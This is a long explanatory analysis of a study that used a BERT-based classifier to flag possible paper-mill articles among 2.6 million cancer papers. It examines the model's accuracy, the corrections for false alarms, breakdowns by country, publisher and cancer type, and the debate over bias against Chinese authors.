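The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the model flags a paper. The model would flag the invented paper at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A higher threshold flags fewer genuine papers but misses more mill articles. The team chose its threshold to favour specificity, which makes sense for a search of this size because among 2.6 million mostly genuine papers, each percentage point of lost specificity adds roughly 25,000 false alarms. The 9.87% figure therefore depends partly on the team's choice of threshold.

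Half of the training papers were mill articles, and the model's probabilities reflect that proportion. In a literature where mill articles are much rarer, a paper with a score of 0.78 would have less than a 78% chance of being a mill product. Scancar and colleagues mention recalibrating the scores as a possible improvement.

### Rival models and settings

The team compared BERT with five related models before choosing it. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. BioBERT and PubMedBERT were trained on biomedical papers, so they might have handled the vocabulary better. Longformer and Clinical-Longformer accept several thousand tokens, enough to process a whole abstract at once, and Clinical-Longformer was further trained on hospital notes.

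Scancar and colleagues chose BERT because it performed well and needed relatively little computing power. With around ten sentences in each of 2.6 million abstracts, the model had to process some 25 million sentences, which counts against the two Longformers. BioBERT and PubMedBERT, however, are about the same size as BERT, so their biomedical training presumably brought little benefit here. By contrast, González-Márquez and colleagues compared eight models of this family, including the original BERT, and found that PubMedBERT was best at grouping papers by field. Biomedical training may matter more for that task, because knowledge of biology helps to tell virology from immunology but may not help much in recognising a stock sentence with a new gene name.

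The team then ran 150 trials to find the best training settings. Such settings include how far the program changes its weights after each error and how many times it goes through the examples. After so many trials, one version is likely to do well on the 771 tuning papers partly by luck, so the team had to keep the 551 test papers out of the process. Scancar and colleagues note that they tried only a limited range of configurations and that a method that needs less computing power might do as well. That would not be surprising, since simple word counts came close to matching a language model in predicting a paper's field.

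### The cancer papers it screened

The team then collected as much original cancer research as it could to run the finished model on. It started with all of PubMed and prepared the text following the method of González-Márquez and colleagues.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All PubMed records in March 2025 | more than 38 million |
| Usable English abstracts, 1975–2025 | 24.8 million |
| Published 1999–2024, without duplicates | 20.2 million |
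| Original journal articles only | 17.4 million |
| At least one cancer term in the title or abstract | 2,647,471 |

The team first dropped records whose abstracts were missing, incomplete, unpunctuated or in another language, because these oddities could have influenced the model. It also dropped the rare abstracts that were unusually short or long.

The restriction to original journal articles excluded literature reviews, clinical trials, retraction notices, corrections and expressions of concern. Paper mills may well produce reviews and trials too, but Scancar and colleagues left them out because each type of article would need its own model if templates differ between types. The 9.87% figure therefore doesn't cover reviews or clinical trials, although trials are the studies that bear most directly on how doctors treat patients.

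To find the cancer papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for 39 terms, counting British and American spellings separately. The terms ranged from "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy" to names of particular diseases such as "melanoma". The search also matched parts of words, so "sarcoma" matched papers on osteosarcoma. It found papers from 11,632 journals.

This method picks up some papers that are not about cancer. The American spelling "tumor" also matches "tumor necrosis factor", a protein that researchers study in arthritis and many other inflammatory diseases, and a paper on diet might mention cancer once in passing. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the list leaves out some cancer terms.

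The researchers also left the 3,853 papers from the training and tuning sets in the collection. About half were retracted mill articles, which the model would be expected to flag because it was trained or tuned on them. Even if it flagged all of these retracted articles, they would make up less than 1% of the 261,245 flagged papers.

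## How accurate the model is and what a flag means

Scancar and colleagues ran two tests on the finished model. The internal test used papers they had set aside from the Retraction Watch articles and their controls. The external test used papers from the integrity experts' lists, with new controls.

| Test | Group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Retracted mill articles | 239 | 37 | 276 |
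| Internal | Controls | 12 | 263 | 275 |
| External | Suspected mill papers | 2,698 | 396 | 3,094 |
| External | Controls | 27 | 3,073 | 3,100 |

The team calculated three scores from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all test papers, both mill articles and controls, that the model classified correctly.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 87% | 96% | 91% |
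| External | 87% | 99% | 93% |

The model catches 87 of every 100 mill articles. Its accuracy rises to 91% when the controls are included, because it did better on them. QUT's press release used the higher figure, saying that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time", which most readers would take to mean the share of mill articles it catches. QUT also described the test papers as "verified examples", although nobody had verified that the controls were genuine.

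Accuracy is a poor guide to how the model performs on the whole literature, because accuracy depends on the share of papers that come from mills. Half of the papers in each test were mill articles. If 10% of cancer papers come from mills, a program that never flags anything will be 90% accurate.

The model's sensitivity was almost the same in both tests, but its specificity was 96% in the internal test and 99% in the external one. This means it flagged 4.4% of the internal controls and 0.9% of the external ones, a fivefold difference that is easy to overlook in the specificity scores. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because at the external rate the model would have flagged two or three of the 275 internal controls instead of 12.

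The internal controls were probably harder to classify. About a quarter of the original controls were highly cited papers from Taiwan, whereas the external ones came from the Nordic countries and four prestigious journals. If that explains the lower specificity, the lower figure may be the better guide to ordinary cancer papers, even though it is based on far fewer papers. Scancar and colleagues found no general pattern among the 39 false alarms, but they thought there were too few to find one.

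The model missed 433 mill articles. Papers from 2014 and 2015 made up 25% of these misses but only 8% of all the test papers. Gastric cancer papers made up 8% of the misses and 4% of the test papers. These comparisons are a little misleading, because half of the test papers were controls, which can't be missed mill articles. If a topic occurs only in mill articles, its share of the misses will be twice its share of the test papers, even if the model misses every topic equally often. This could explain the gastric cancer figures. Papers from 2014, however, made up 12% of the misses and 3% of the test papers, which is too large a difference to explain this way, so the model seems to be worse at recognising some of the older mill articles.

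### The check on papers with wrong reagents

Scancar and colleagues also ran the model on 873 cancer papers in which Byrne's group had found wrong nucleotide sequences or cell lines that nobody could trace. They first removed 29 papers that were already in the training, tuning or test sets.

| Problem in the papers | Papers | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines that could not be verified | 193 | 130 | 67% |
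| Wrong sequences, found in the Seek & Blastn search | 567 | 425 | 75% |
| Wrong sequences, found in *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene* | 113 | 75 | 66% |
| All | 873 | 630 | 72% |

Nobody knows how many of the 873 papers came from mills, so the 72% does not measure sensitivity. If all of them came from mills, the model missed more than a quarter. If only about four fifths did, the result is roughly what one would expect from the internal test. The check also does not measure specificity, because it included no papers known to be genuine.

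The model had no information about reagents, yet it flagged papers with wrong reagent sequences about seven times as often as cancer papers in general. This is evidence that its flags are related to something other than wording. If the model had learned only an irrelevant quirk of the training data, there would be no obvious reason for papers with wrong sequences to have that quirk so often.

A comparison with all cancer papers makes the model look too good, though. Many of the 873 were in *Oncology Reports*, and the model flagged 38% of all cancer papers from that journal's publisher, Spandidos. The model might flag papers with wrong reagents about twice as often as similar papers, rather than seven times as often. Scancar and colleagues do not report the best comparison, which would be with papers from the same journals and years, on the same kinds of genes, whose sequences were correct.

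They write that the model detected problematic papers "without circular validation". That is fair for the labels, but the choice of papers was not entirely independent of wording. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* describes how its researchers found some of the papers by searching for studies of 17 genes, one microRNA and two chemotherapy drugs, and in some cases by asking PubMed for papers similar to ones they already suspected. Nearly all the faulty papers from these searches had authors in China. A model that reacted to these topics, or to the English of these authors, would also have flagged them. Most of the study's faulty papers came from screening two journals, which avoids searching by similarity but not the possible effect of topic or language.

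Some of the errors must also be innocent. Pathmendra and colleagues list several ways a careful laboratory could publish a wrong sequence. The public record of a recently discovered gene may itself be wrong, or a researcher may confuse two genes with similar names. Inexperienced researchers with little supervision may not understand what a particular reagent requires. The model should leave many of these papers unflagged, so a result of 100% would have been more worrying than 72%.

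### The chance that a flagged paper comes from a mill

The test scores alone do not give the positive predictive value, the share of flagged papers that really come from mills, because it also depends on the prevalence. Nobody knows the prevalence, so Scancar and colleagues assumed that 10% of cancer papers come from mills. With the rounded scores from the internal test, the formula for positive predictive value gives:

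(0.87 × 0.10) ÷ (0.87 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90) = 0.087 ÷ 0.123 ≈ 0.7

On this estimate, about three in ten flagged papers are false alarms, or roughly 78,000 of the 261,245. The team chose this more cautious estimate over the much higher precision of 0.92 that the external test scores would have given.

The positive predictive value also depends on the assumed prevalence. If only 3% of cancer papers came from mills, the share Adam Day estimated for biology and medicine in 2022, it would be 0.38 with the internal scores and 0.76 with the external ones.

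The assumptions behind the 0.7 figure do not quite fit the team's main result. If 10% of the literature came from mills and the model performed on all of it as it did in the internal test, it would have flagged about 12.6% of papers, 8.7% correctly and 3.9% wrongly. It flagged 9.87%, so either the prevalence is below 10% or the model performs differently on the literature than it did in the test.

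### Correcting the 9.87% for test error

There is no need to guess the prevalence, because the flag rate itself contains information about it. Flagged papers are a mixture of mill articles that the model caught and genuine papers that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for the prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

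prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Scancar and colleagues did not publish this calculation. The results below come from applying the formula to their counts. With the unrounded internal scores, it runs:

(0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) ÷ (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1) = 0.0551 ÷ 0.8223 ≈ 0.067

The corrected prevalence is therefore about 6.7%. Using the external scores, it is 10.4%, slightly more than the share of papers the model flagged, because the mill articles it missed would outnumber its false alarms. The table also includes some specificities that neither test produced, each paired with 87% sensitivity.

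| Specificity | Where it comes from | Corrected prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | External test | 10.4% | 0.92 |
| 98.0% | Assumed | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| 95.6% | Internal test | 6.7% | 0.59 |
| 94.0% | Assumed | 4.8% | 0.42 |
| 92.0% | Assumed | 2.4% | 0.21 |
| 90.1% | Assumed | 0% | 0 |

The internal scores imply that about 153,000 of the 261,245 flagged papers are mill articles and about 108,000 are false alarms. The external scores imply about 241,000 mill articles and 21,000 false alarms. Almost all of the gap comes from a difference of three and a half percentage points in specificity.

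In the extreme case in the last row, the model wrongly flags just under 10% of genuine papers. These false alarms alone would produce the 9.87%, even if the literature contained no mill articles. That scenario is ruled out because journals have already retracted thousands of them, but a lower error rate could still change the conclusion. A specificity of about 92.5% would bring the prevalence down to 3%, no higher than Day's estimate for biomedicine as a whole.

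Overestimating the model's sensitivity has the opposite effect, making the prevalence estimate too low. Both tests used mill articles that had already been caught, and the model probably does worse on articles from undetected mills. If its sensitivity to all mill articles were 70% rather than 87%, the corrected prevalence would be 8.4% with the internal specificity and 13.0% with the external one. The positive predictive value would hardly change, because at a given flag rate it depends almost entirely on how often the model flags genuine papers.

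### What the published margin of error covers

Scancar and colleagues give a very narrow interval for their main result, from 9.83% to 9.90%. They calculated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws 2.6 million papers at random from the original collection, allowing repeats, and calculates the share that the model flagged. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

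This procedure measures how much the flag rate would vary by chance if the researchers had drawn a different sample of the same size. With 2.6 million papers, it would barely vary, so the interval is very narrow. But the procedure doesn't check whether the flags are correct, and an inaccurate model could get an equally narrow interval.

The team did not calculate confidence intervals for the test scores, reasoning that it had measured them on fixed sets of papers. But the 275 internal controls are a small sample of the genuine papers it could have chosen. The model classified 263 of them correctly, which, by a standard formula for proportions, is compatible with a true specificity of about 92.5% to 97.5%. The corrected prevalence would then be between about 3% and 9%. The 3,100 external controls give a much narrower range of 10.0% to 10.7%, but that range holds only if they resemble the genuine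 papers in the rest of the literature. The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of controls affects the prevalence estimate more than chance does.

Day raised the question of false alarms again in the summer of 2026, when Barnett's team used the model in a study of citations. According to 许 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a Chinese news report, Day said it was unclear whether wrongly flagged papers had affected the results. Barnett replied that some flagged papers might be genuine, but that the sample was too large for this to change the overall trends. This is a good answer if the model's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across the literature. If it makes more of them in some fields or countries than in others, a larger sample makes the results more precise but does not correct the bias.

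### Evidence from the early 2000s

Older papers provide another check on the model's specificity. The model flagged only about 1% of the cancer papers published each year in the early 2000s. Paper mills had hardly begun then, so most of those flags were presumably false alarms.

Even without that assumption, the false-alarm rate for papers from those years can't have been higher than the 1% flagged overall, as long as the model flags mill articles more often than genuine ones. Its specificity for those papers must therefore have been at least about 99%. With the 4.4% false-alarm rate from the internal test, the model would have flagged at least 4.4% of the papers, even if all of them were genuine.

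The model flagged very few of the early papers, even though they include dull and badly written ones from ordinary hospitals and laboratories. This is useful evidence of its specificity because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of controls. If the same specificity held in later years, the estimate of 10.4% would be about right.

There are several reasons to doubt that it did. In 2002 hardly anyone published on microRNAs or long non-coding RNAs in cancer, two of the most common subjects among the retracted articles. Honest papers on those subjects are the ones the model is most likely to mistake for mill articles, and nearly all of them appeared after 2002. Chinese institutions also published a much smaller share of cancer research then. More recently, honest researchers may have picked up stock phrases from a literature that already contained many mill articles.

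Scancar and colleagues suggest that the model may have flagged so few papers from before 2010 because most of the retracted articles it was trained on date from 2013 to 2023. Scientific English changes over time, so an abstract from 2001 may get a low score because of its age, whether it is genuine or not.

The same reasoning limits the false-alarm rate in other groups. The model flagged 2% of papers from the United States, so its false-alarm rate there can't be above 2%. Specificity varies across the literature. It is probably close to 99% for American papers and early ones, and could be well below 96% for recent laboratory studies of one molecule in one tumour. The flag rate alone can't separate false alarms from mill articles in that last group, because both would raise it.

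An audit would be the most direct way to test the model's accuracy. Researchers could take a few hundred flagged papers at random, along with unflagged papers on similar subjects, ask the authors for their raw data, and check the images and sequences by hand. This would be slow, and many authors would not reply, as the editor of *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* found. Scancar and colleagues report no such audit, but they propose manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers in future work, for use as controls.

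### How sure anyone is of the labels

All the scores are based on the assumption that the test papers' labels are correct. Scancar and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

Retraction Watch added the "Paper Mill" reason to its database in February 2021 for papers "believed or known" to come from a mill. It changed the definition on 28 February 2025. Staff now use the reason when a journal, publisher or institution states that a paper came from a mill, or when the paper is on a list of mill papers. They may also use it when they themselves find that a paper meets several criteria for a mill product. The BMJ team used the database as it stood in June 2025.

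Retraction Watch's *Building The Database* (2023) explains that the staff supplement what publishers disclose with the site's own reporting, universities' findings and sometimes other news media. This probably makes the "Paper Mill" label more reliable, since publishers' notices are often vague. It also means that one label may follow a university's investigation while another reflects an editor's suspicion about a batch of similar manuscripts.

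The external test relies instead on signs of image manipulation. Experts had found these signs in the suspected mill papers, which came from spreadsheets compiled by anonymous PubPeer contributors. Such signs do not prove that a mill was involved, and Scancar and colleagues note that the experts' methods and openness vary. The team removed papers that also appeared in the Retraction Watch set and describes the remaining papers as entirely independent of Retraction Watch. But Retraction Watch accepts lists of mill papers as grounds for its label, so both sets may rely partly on the same investigations.

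Wrong labels can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose that five of the 275 internal controls were undetected mill articles and that the model flagged all five. The test would count these correct decisions as false alarms. The true false-alarm rate would be 7 in 270, or 2.6%, and the corrected prevalence would rise from 6.7% to about 8.7%. Similarly, if the model didn't flag an honest paper that had been wrongly retracted, the test would count that correct decision as a miss.

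The more serious possibility is that the training and test labels are wrong in the same way. If editors were quicker to suspect a mill when a paper was about microRNAs, for instance, the model would learn to flag microRNA papers. The same editors labelled the test set, so the test would count some of the wrong flags as correct and wouldn't reveal the bias.

### What a flag can mean

A flag means that the wording of a title and abstract, averaged over the sentences, is closer to that of the retracted mill articles than to that of the controls. The model did not examine the data, figures or methods. Some journalists dropped the distinction between similar wording and fraud, at least in headlines such as EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake*, although that article adds that flagged papers are not automatically fraudulent.

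Many flagged papers are probably mill products, but Scancar and colleagues list four other possibilities. One is misconduct without a mill. A doctor who invents a study alone, copying the pattern of published abstracts, may produce much the same text as a mill would.

A flagged paper may also be a genuine study that a mill used as a template. A study with a clear structure is an obvious choice. If the mill sells hundreds of copies with the gene names changed and journals retract some of them, the model will learn the wording of the retracted copies and flag the original too. This would be especially unfair to its authors, whose work the mill had already stolen.

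Researchers can also imitate mill articles unknowingly. They often learn to write abstracts by reading others in their field, particularly if English is not their first language. In a field with many mill articles, a student who ran real experiments may pick up the mills' phrases and write an abstract that resembles theirs.

The last possibility is that the model made a mistake. Nobody can see which features of the text the model relies on, so researchers whose paper is flagged cannot find out what triggered the flag or point to a sentence that the model misread.

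Some flagged papers are more likely than others to have come from a mill. The positive predictive value is an average over all flagged papers, from those with scores close to 1 to those that barely passed the threshold. It also varies across the literature. A flag on an osteosarcoma study from a journal with dozens of mill retractions is stronger evidence than a flag on a survey of patients in a field where mills have rarely been found. Scancar and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason for a person to look at the paper, and they studied overall patterns rather than accusing individual authors.

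The absence of a flag is more informative, at least in theory. With either set of test scores, only about 1% to 1.5% of the unflagged papers, or 24,000 to 35,000 articles, would come from mills. That estimate relies on the 87% sensitivity, which the team measured on mills that had already been caught.

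## Which papers were flagged, by year, country, publisher and cancer type

The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China but about 2% of those from the United States, and 22% of papers on gastric cancer but less than 2% of those on epidemiology. Paper mills may well have been most active where the shares are highest, but the training data could also affect the shares. The retracted articles used to train the model often came from China and often dealt with microRNAs, lung cancer or liver cancer. The model should therefore detect mill articles on those subjects more easily than others, and it probably also wrongly flags more genuine papers on them. Both effects would raise the flagged share for those subjects even if mills were equally active everywhere.

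### The rise until 2022 and the slight fall afterwards

The flagged share rose from around 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s, doubling roughly every five years. Scancar and colleagues report that in one recent year the model flagged 26,457 of 171,656 papers (15.4%), which was a tenth of all the flags since 1999. The yearly number of flagged papers grew even faster than the share, because the cancer literature was growing too. From 1999 to 2022, that number followed an exponential curve with an R² of 0.92, which means that the curve accounts for 92% of the variation between years.

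It isn't quite clear how high the peak was. QUT's press release gives "over 16 per cent in 2022", while the article gives 15.4% for a year that Scancar and colleagues do not name. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, assigns the 15.4% to 2022 without explaining why. If that is right, QUT's figure is too high, but if the 15.4% is for 2020 or 2021, both figures can be correct. The model's errors matter more than this disagreement. Correcting the 15.4% for test error gives a true share of 13.4% with the internal test scores and 16.8% with the external ones.

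The real rise was probably less steep than the rise in flagged papers. Scancar and colleagues caution that the counts before 2010 may be too low because the model was trained mostly on articles from 2013 to 2023, and that some older papers may be undetected mill products. In testing, the model was worse at recognising some of the older mill articles. This affects the years around 2010 more than the early 2000s, when there were few mills.

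After 2022, the number of flagged papers fell slightly for two years. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers and researchers had begun to act against paper mills, mills had switched to new templates after the rise of generative AI, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

The delay at PubMed is the least convincing explanation for 2023. The team downloaded the records in March 2025, more than a year after the last papers of 2023 came out. A delay would also lower the number of flagged papers but not their share, unless journals that are slow to appear in PubMed publish a higher proportion of mill articles. New templates also explain 2024 better than 2023, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and many of the papers published in the following months must have been written before then.

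Publishers' efforts are therefore the most likely of the three explanations for the drop in 2023. The mass retractions at Hindawi would not have lowered the count by themselves, because PubMed keeps most retracted articles and the team left them in its collection. To reduce the number of flagged papers, publishers would have had to check new manuscripts more strictly or close journals and special issues that had accepted paper-mill articles.

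The slight fall in flagged papers after 2022 could also have happened without any drop in the mills' output. The retracted articles used to train the model also peaked in 2022, and journals often take years to retract a paper. The model therefore had fewer examples of how mills wrote in 2023 and 2024 and may have missed more of their work. Two years of slight decline are too few to show which explanation is right.

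Nearly all of the rise in flagged papers came before ChatGPT, and the numbers fell afterwards. This rules out a popular account, given in Future Campus' *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research*, that the rate has risen "massively since the arrival of easily-accessible Large Language Models".

### Countries

Scancar and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its first author's institution. That is where the possible customers work, but the mill may be elsewhere. The table lists the six highest shares among the 25 countries with the most flagged papers, so a small country with a higher share but few papers would not appear. The last row is the totals minus China's figures, so it includes any papers with no known country.

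| Country | Flagged papers | Cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 6,578 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 6,615 | 13% |
| All papers except China's | 83,338 | 2,149,799 | 3.9% |

China produced 19% of the cancer papers but 68% of the flagged ones. The other five countries in the table together produced less than 5% of the flagged papers. The United States had the second-highest number, 10,511, but only because it publishes so much cancer research. Future Campus reports that the model flagged 764 Australian papers.

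Scancar and colleagues point out that earlier studies also traced most known paper-mill articles to China. But those studies, like the model's training set, relied largely on retractions, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. A public dispute arose in the spring of 2026 over how far China's share of the flagged papers reflects bias in the model.

Outside the seven countries in the table, the model flagged only about 4% of papers. This group includes Japan, Italy, South Korea and most other countries where English is a foreign language. Its low share is hard to explain if the model flagged Chinese authors' papers simply because they were written in a second language. Iran and Egypt are exceptions, but the controls included few if any ordinary papers from either country, so the model may have learned little about how honest researchers there write.

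The 3.9% is also an upper limit on the average false-alarm rate for the four fifths of the literature written outside China, as the 1% was for the early 2000s. The false-alarm rate in the internal test was higher, at 4.4%.

Because the Chinese share is so much higher than the rest, any group of papers with many Chinese authors will tend to have a high flagged share, whatever its subject or publisher. If c is the fraction of papers from China, and both rates stay at their averages, the expected share is:

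expected share = 0.357 × c + 0.039 × (1 − c)

If China produced 36% of a year's papers, for example, the formula gives 15.3%, close to the 15.4% that the model flagged in the recent year for which the team gives counts. China's growing output therefore probably accounts for part of the rise since 1999, but it can't account for all of it. In the early 2000s, when most papers came from outside China, the model flagged about 1% of all papers, so the rate in the rest of the world must have been well below its later average of 3.9%.

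### Publishers

Small and medium-sized publishers had the highest shares of flagged papers, but the biggest publishers had the largest numbers. The team again looked at the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers.

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 4,199 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 2,776 | 45% |
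| E-Century Publishing Corporation | 4,620 | 10,510 | 44% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 49,796 | 38% |
| Ivyspring International Publisher | 3,065 | 10,069 | 30% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 10,302 | 30% |

The figures for the top two publishers each cover only the cancer papers in a single journal. Verduci's journal is the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and International Scientific Literature's is *Medical Science Monitor*.

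The model flagged around 10% of papers from Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, close to the average for the whole literature. That came to 40,293 papers at Springer Nature, 39,753 at Elsevier and 28,330 at Wiley, across more than 500 journals. Together these three companies published 41% of all flagged papers, while the six publishers in the table published 13%.

Verduci, International Scientific Literature, E-Century and Spandidos all have flagged shares above 36%, the average for China, so even having only Chinese authors would not fully explain their figures. Publication dates could explain some of the difference, because flags became more common over the years and a publisher with mostly recent papers would have a higher share. But the effect would have to be very large to bring Verduci to 67%.

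The training set is a more serious worry for Spandidos, which published more of the retracted training articles than any company except Wiley. The team removed journal-specific formatting from the abstracts, but editors also affect the wording, such as how an abstract introduces the aim of a study. If Spandidos's editors reworded abstracts to a common pattern, the model could have learned that pattern and flagged the publisher's honest papers as well. Wiley's average share of flagged papers is only weak evidence against this kind of bias. Wiley supplied the most training articles, but most of them came from Hindawi, and the share for Wiley as a whole is a poor guide to how the model treats the former Hindawi journals.

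Evidence that does not depend on wording suggests that the high shares are at least partly real. For example, Park's group found a high rate of wrong nucleotide sequences in *Oncology Reports*, a Spandidos journal. Scancar and colleagues also note that other researchers had found problematic papers at publishers with high shares, and that the Chinese government had described some of them as "in conflict with academic rigour". The integrity experts' lists support the large numbers at the biggest companies, since Springer Nature had the most suspected papers, followed by Wiley and Spandidos. Big publishers tend to rank high on those lists, as they do in the flag counts, because they publish more papers.

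### Cancer types

The team used an AI-based labelling tool to identify each paper's cancer type from its title, abstract and subject terms. Gastric, bone and liver cancer had the highest shares of flagged papers.

| Cancer type | Flagged papers | Cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric | 18,398 | 82,690 | 22% |
| Bone | 8,458 | 39,433 | 21% |
| Liver | 26,730 | 136,719 | 20% |

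For most other cancers the share was between 10% and 15%. Breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers had the lowest shares. Lung cancer had the most flagged papers, 28,435, in large part because of the size of the field. QUT lists it among the cancers with especially high rates, but its share was below that of liver cancer.

Scancar and colleagues suggest that gastric and liver papers are so prominent partly because both diseases are common in China. Under the formula for the effect of Chinese authorship, that effect alone would bring the gastric share to 22% if about 58% of gastric cancer papers came from China. For liver cancer, the proportion from China would have to be about 49%. Proportions that high are possible because Chinese hospitals do so much work on these diseases, so Chinese authorship may explain most of the two cancers' prominence. If it does, their high shares add little separate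 evidence about where mills operate.

The team also suggests that mills may have exploited gastric and liver cancer as popular subjects in which nobody checked the cells. Gastric lines make up 25% of all misidentified cell lines and liver lines 15%, and some of them, such as BGC-823 and BEL-7402, appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. Mills may also have stayed with these cancers because a company with a working template for gastric cancer has little reason to write a new one.

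The inertia argument is plausible, but the cell lines are weak evidence for it. The percentages are of cell lines, not papers, so they do not show how often researchers used the cells. Honest laboratories also often use misidentified lines.

The rankings of cancer types only partly match the training set. Lung, liver, colorectal, gastric and brain cancer were the most frequent among the retracted articles used for training, and lung and liver cancer also have the most flagged papers. In the ranking by share, however, bone cancer comes second even though it was not among those five. Colorectal and brain cancer did not reach the top three.

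One weakness of this comparison is that bone cancer, with only 1.5% of the papers, could have been far more common among the retracted articles than in the literature at large and still have missed the top five. Breast cancer may have been less common among the retracted articles than in the literature at large, since it is a very large field but also missed the top five. It has one of the lowest flagged shares. The model could have learned to associate some cancers with mills and others with honest work from how often each occurred among the retracted articles and the controls.

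The model does not flag papers for their subject alone, since it left 78% of the gastric cancer papers unflagged. Lou's group also found many suspected duplicate images in its cluster of osteosarcoma papers, which is independent evidence for the bone cancer result. No comparable check exists for gastric or liver cancer as a whole. Researchers could test the gastric cancer result by removing every gastric cancer paper from the training set, retraining the model and counting how many gastric cancer papers it still flags. If the share stayed near 22%, the flags would be due to the wording of the abstracts rather than the name of the disease.

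### Research areas

The flagged share varied even more between research areas. It was above 10% in cancer biology and fundamental research, in the development or evaluation of treatments, and in diagnosis and prognosis. It was below 2% in epidemiology and population studies, in health systems and policy, and in work on survivorship, supportive care and the end of life. The labelling tool could assign a paper to several areas, so a study of a microRNA as both a marker and a drug target would count more than once.

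Scancar and colleagues see the concentration in fundamental research as support for the model, because an earlier study of retracted mill articles had found the same thing. The concentration is also plausible because single-gene studies are easy to fake. But it almost exactly matches the training set, where cancer biology and cancer therapy were the most common areas among the retracted articles, followed by diagnosis. The same three areas have the highest flagged shares.

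The low figures are therefore hard to interpret. A share below 2% shows that the model wrongly flags few epidemiology papers, but it doesn't show that mills avoid the field. Epidemiology papers were slightly over-represented among the mill articles that the model missed in testing, so it seems to be worse at recognising them. A mill that sold invented patient surveys would use stock sentences that are rare in the training data, and readers would have no gene sequences or blots to check. Such papers could escape both the model and the critics whose complaints led to the retractions it was trained on.

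### High-impact journals

Scancar and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of journals by impact factor in each year, to test a common assumption among researchers that mills published mainly in obscure journals. The share of papers the model flagged in this group was low in the early 2000s and rose steadily to 11.7% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers). If the team's count of 26,457 flagged papers is also for 2022, the share in all other journals that year was about 16.2%, only 4.5 percentage points higher.

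A later study by Barnett's team flagged a similar share, 12.3%, of 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals, 许 reports. Both studies used the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the flags are correct.

This pattern is harder than the others to attribute to the training set. More than a third of the controls came from *Cell* and three other prestigious journals, so if the model learned anything about prestige, it should have learned to associate the style of leading journals with genuine work and flagged fewer of their papers. This may not hold for the specialist cancer journals in the top tenth, however, because their genuine papers can read quite differently from those in *Cell*.

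Reagent checks again provide evidence independent of the model. Pathmendra's group found wrong reagent sequences in many *Molecular Cancer* papers. Some of those errors will have been honest, but they show that a high impact factor does not guarantee careful checking of experiments.

The journals in the top tenth also changed over the period, and the lowest impact factor needed to enter the group rose from 3 in 1999 to 7 in 2021. Scancar and colleagues think that pressure to publish may have driven up both impact factors and the number of flagged papers. Mills also have a direct reason to target prestigious journals, because they can charge more for a place in them. Some journals may have entered the group partly because they had published mill articles, which tend to cite one another and so raise the impact factor of the journals that print them. If so, the rise in flagged papers in the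 top tenth reflects both mills getting into good journals and journals that mills already used moving up in rank.

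## The dispute over bias against Chinese authors, spring 2026

In April and May 2026 *The BMJ* posted letters that criticised the study. Readers' objections usually appear on the journal's website as rapid responses of up to 600 words, which leaves little room to test them. According to the rules printed with the responses to McCartney's *Early cancer diagnosis*, an unrelated column, rapid responses are not journal articles and PubMed does not index them, although editors later turn some into letters, which PubMed does index.

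The most serious objection to the study is that the model may have learned to recognise Chinese research instead of fabricated research. More than two thirds of the flagged papers came from China, so such a bias would affect both the main result and the comparison between countries. It would also cast suspicion on tens of thousands of honest researchers.

### What the model could have learned instead

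A model trained to tell two groups of texts apart can use any difference between them. Most of the paper-mill articles came from China, but only about 5% of the controls did. The rest of the controls were Nordic, Taiwanese or from four elite journals.

A program that ignored the text and flagged every paper whose first author works in China would catch as many as about 94% of the mill articles in the two test sets combined. If almost none of the controls had first authors working in China, it would classify about 97% of all the test papers correctly, compared with 93% for the real model. A program with no information about fabrication could therefore have beaten the model, so the high test scores can't show what the model learned.

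The model did not receive the authors' addresses, so a paper's country could affect its score only through the title and abstract. An abstract may mention where the patients lived or use phrases common among Chinese authors. The study's subject and scale are other possible clues.

An honest study of one microRNA in 60 patients with gastric cancer, written by doctors at a provincial Chinese hospital, would resemble the mill articles in country, topic and prestige, but none of the control groups contained many papers like it.

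The Taiwanese controls do less to reduce bias than they seem to. They give the model examples of English written by Mandarin speakers, but they were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, so they were not typical. Many Taiwanese abstracts also name Taiwan, and the model could have learned to associate that word with genuine papers. It would then be less likely to flag Taiwanese papers without becoming any fairer to authors in Shanghai or Wuhan.

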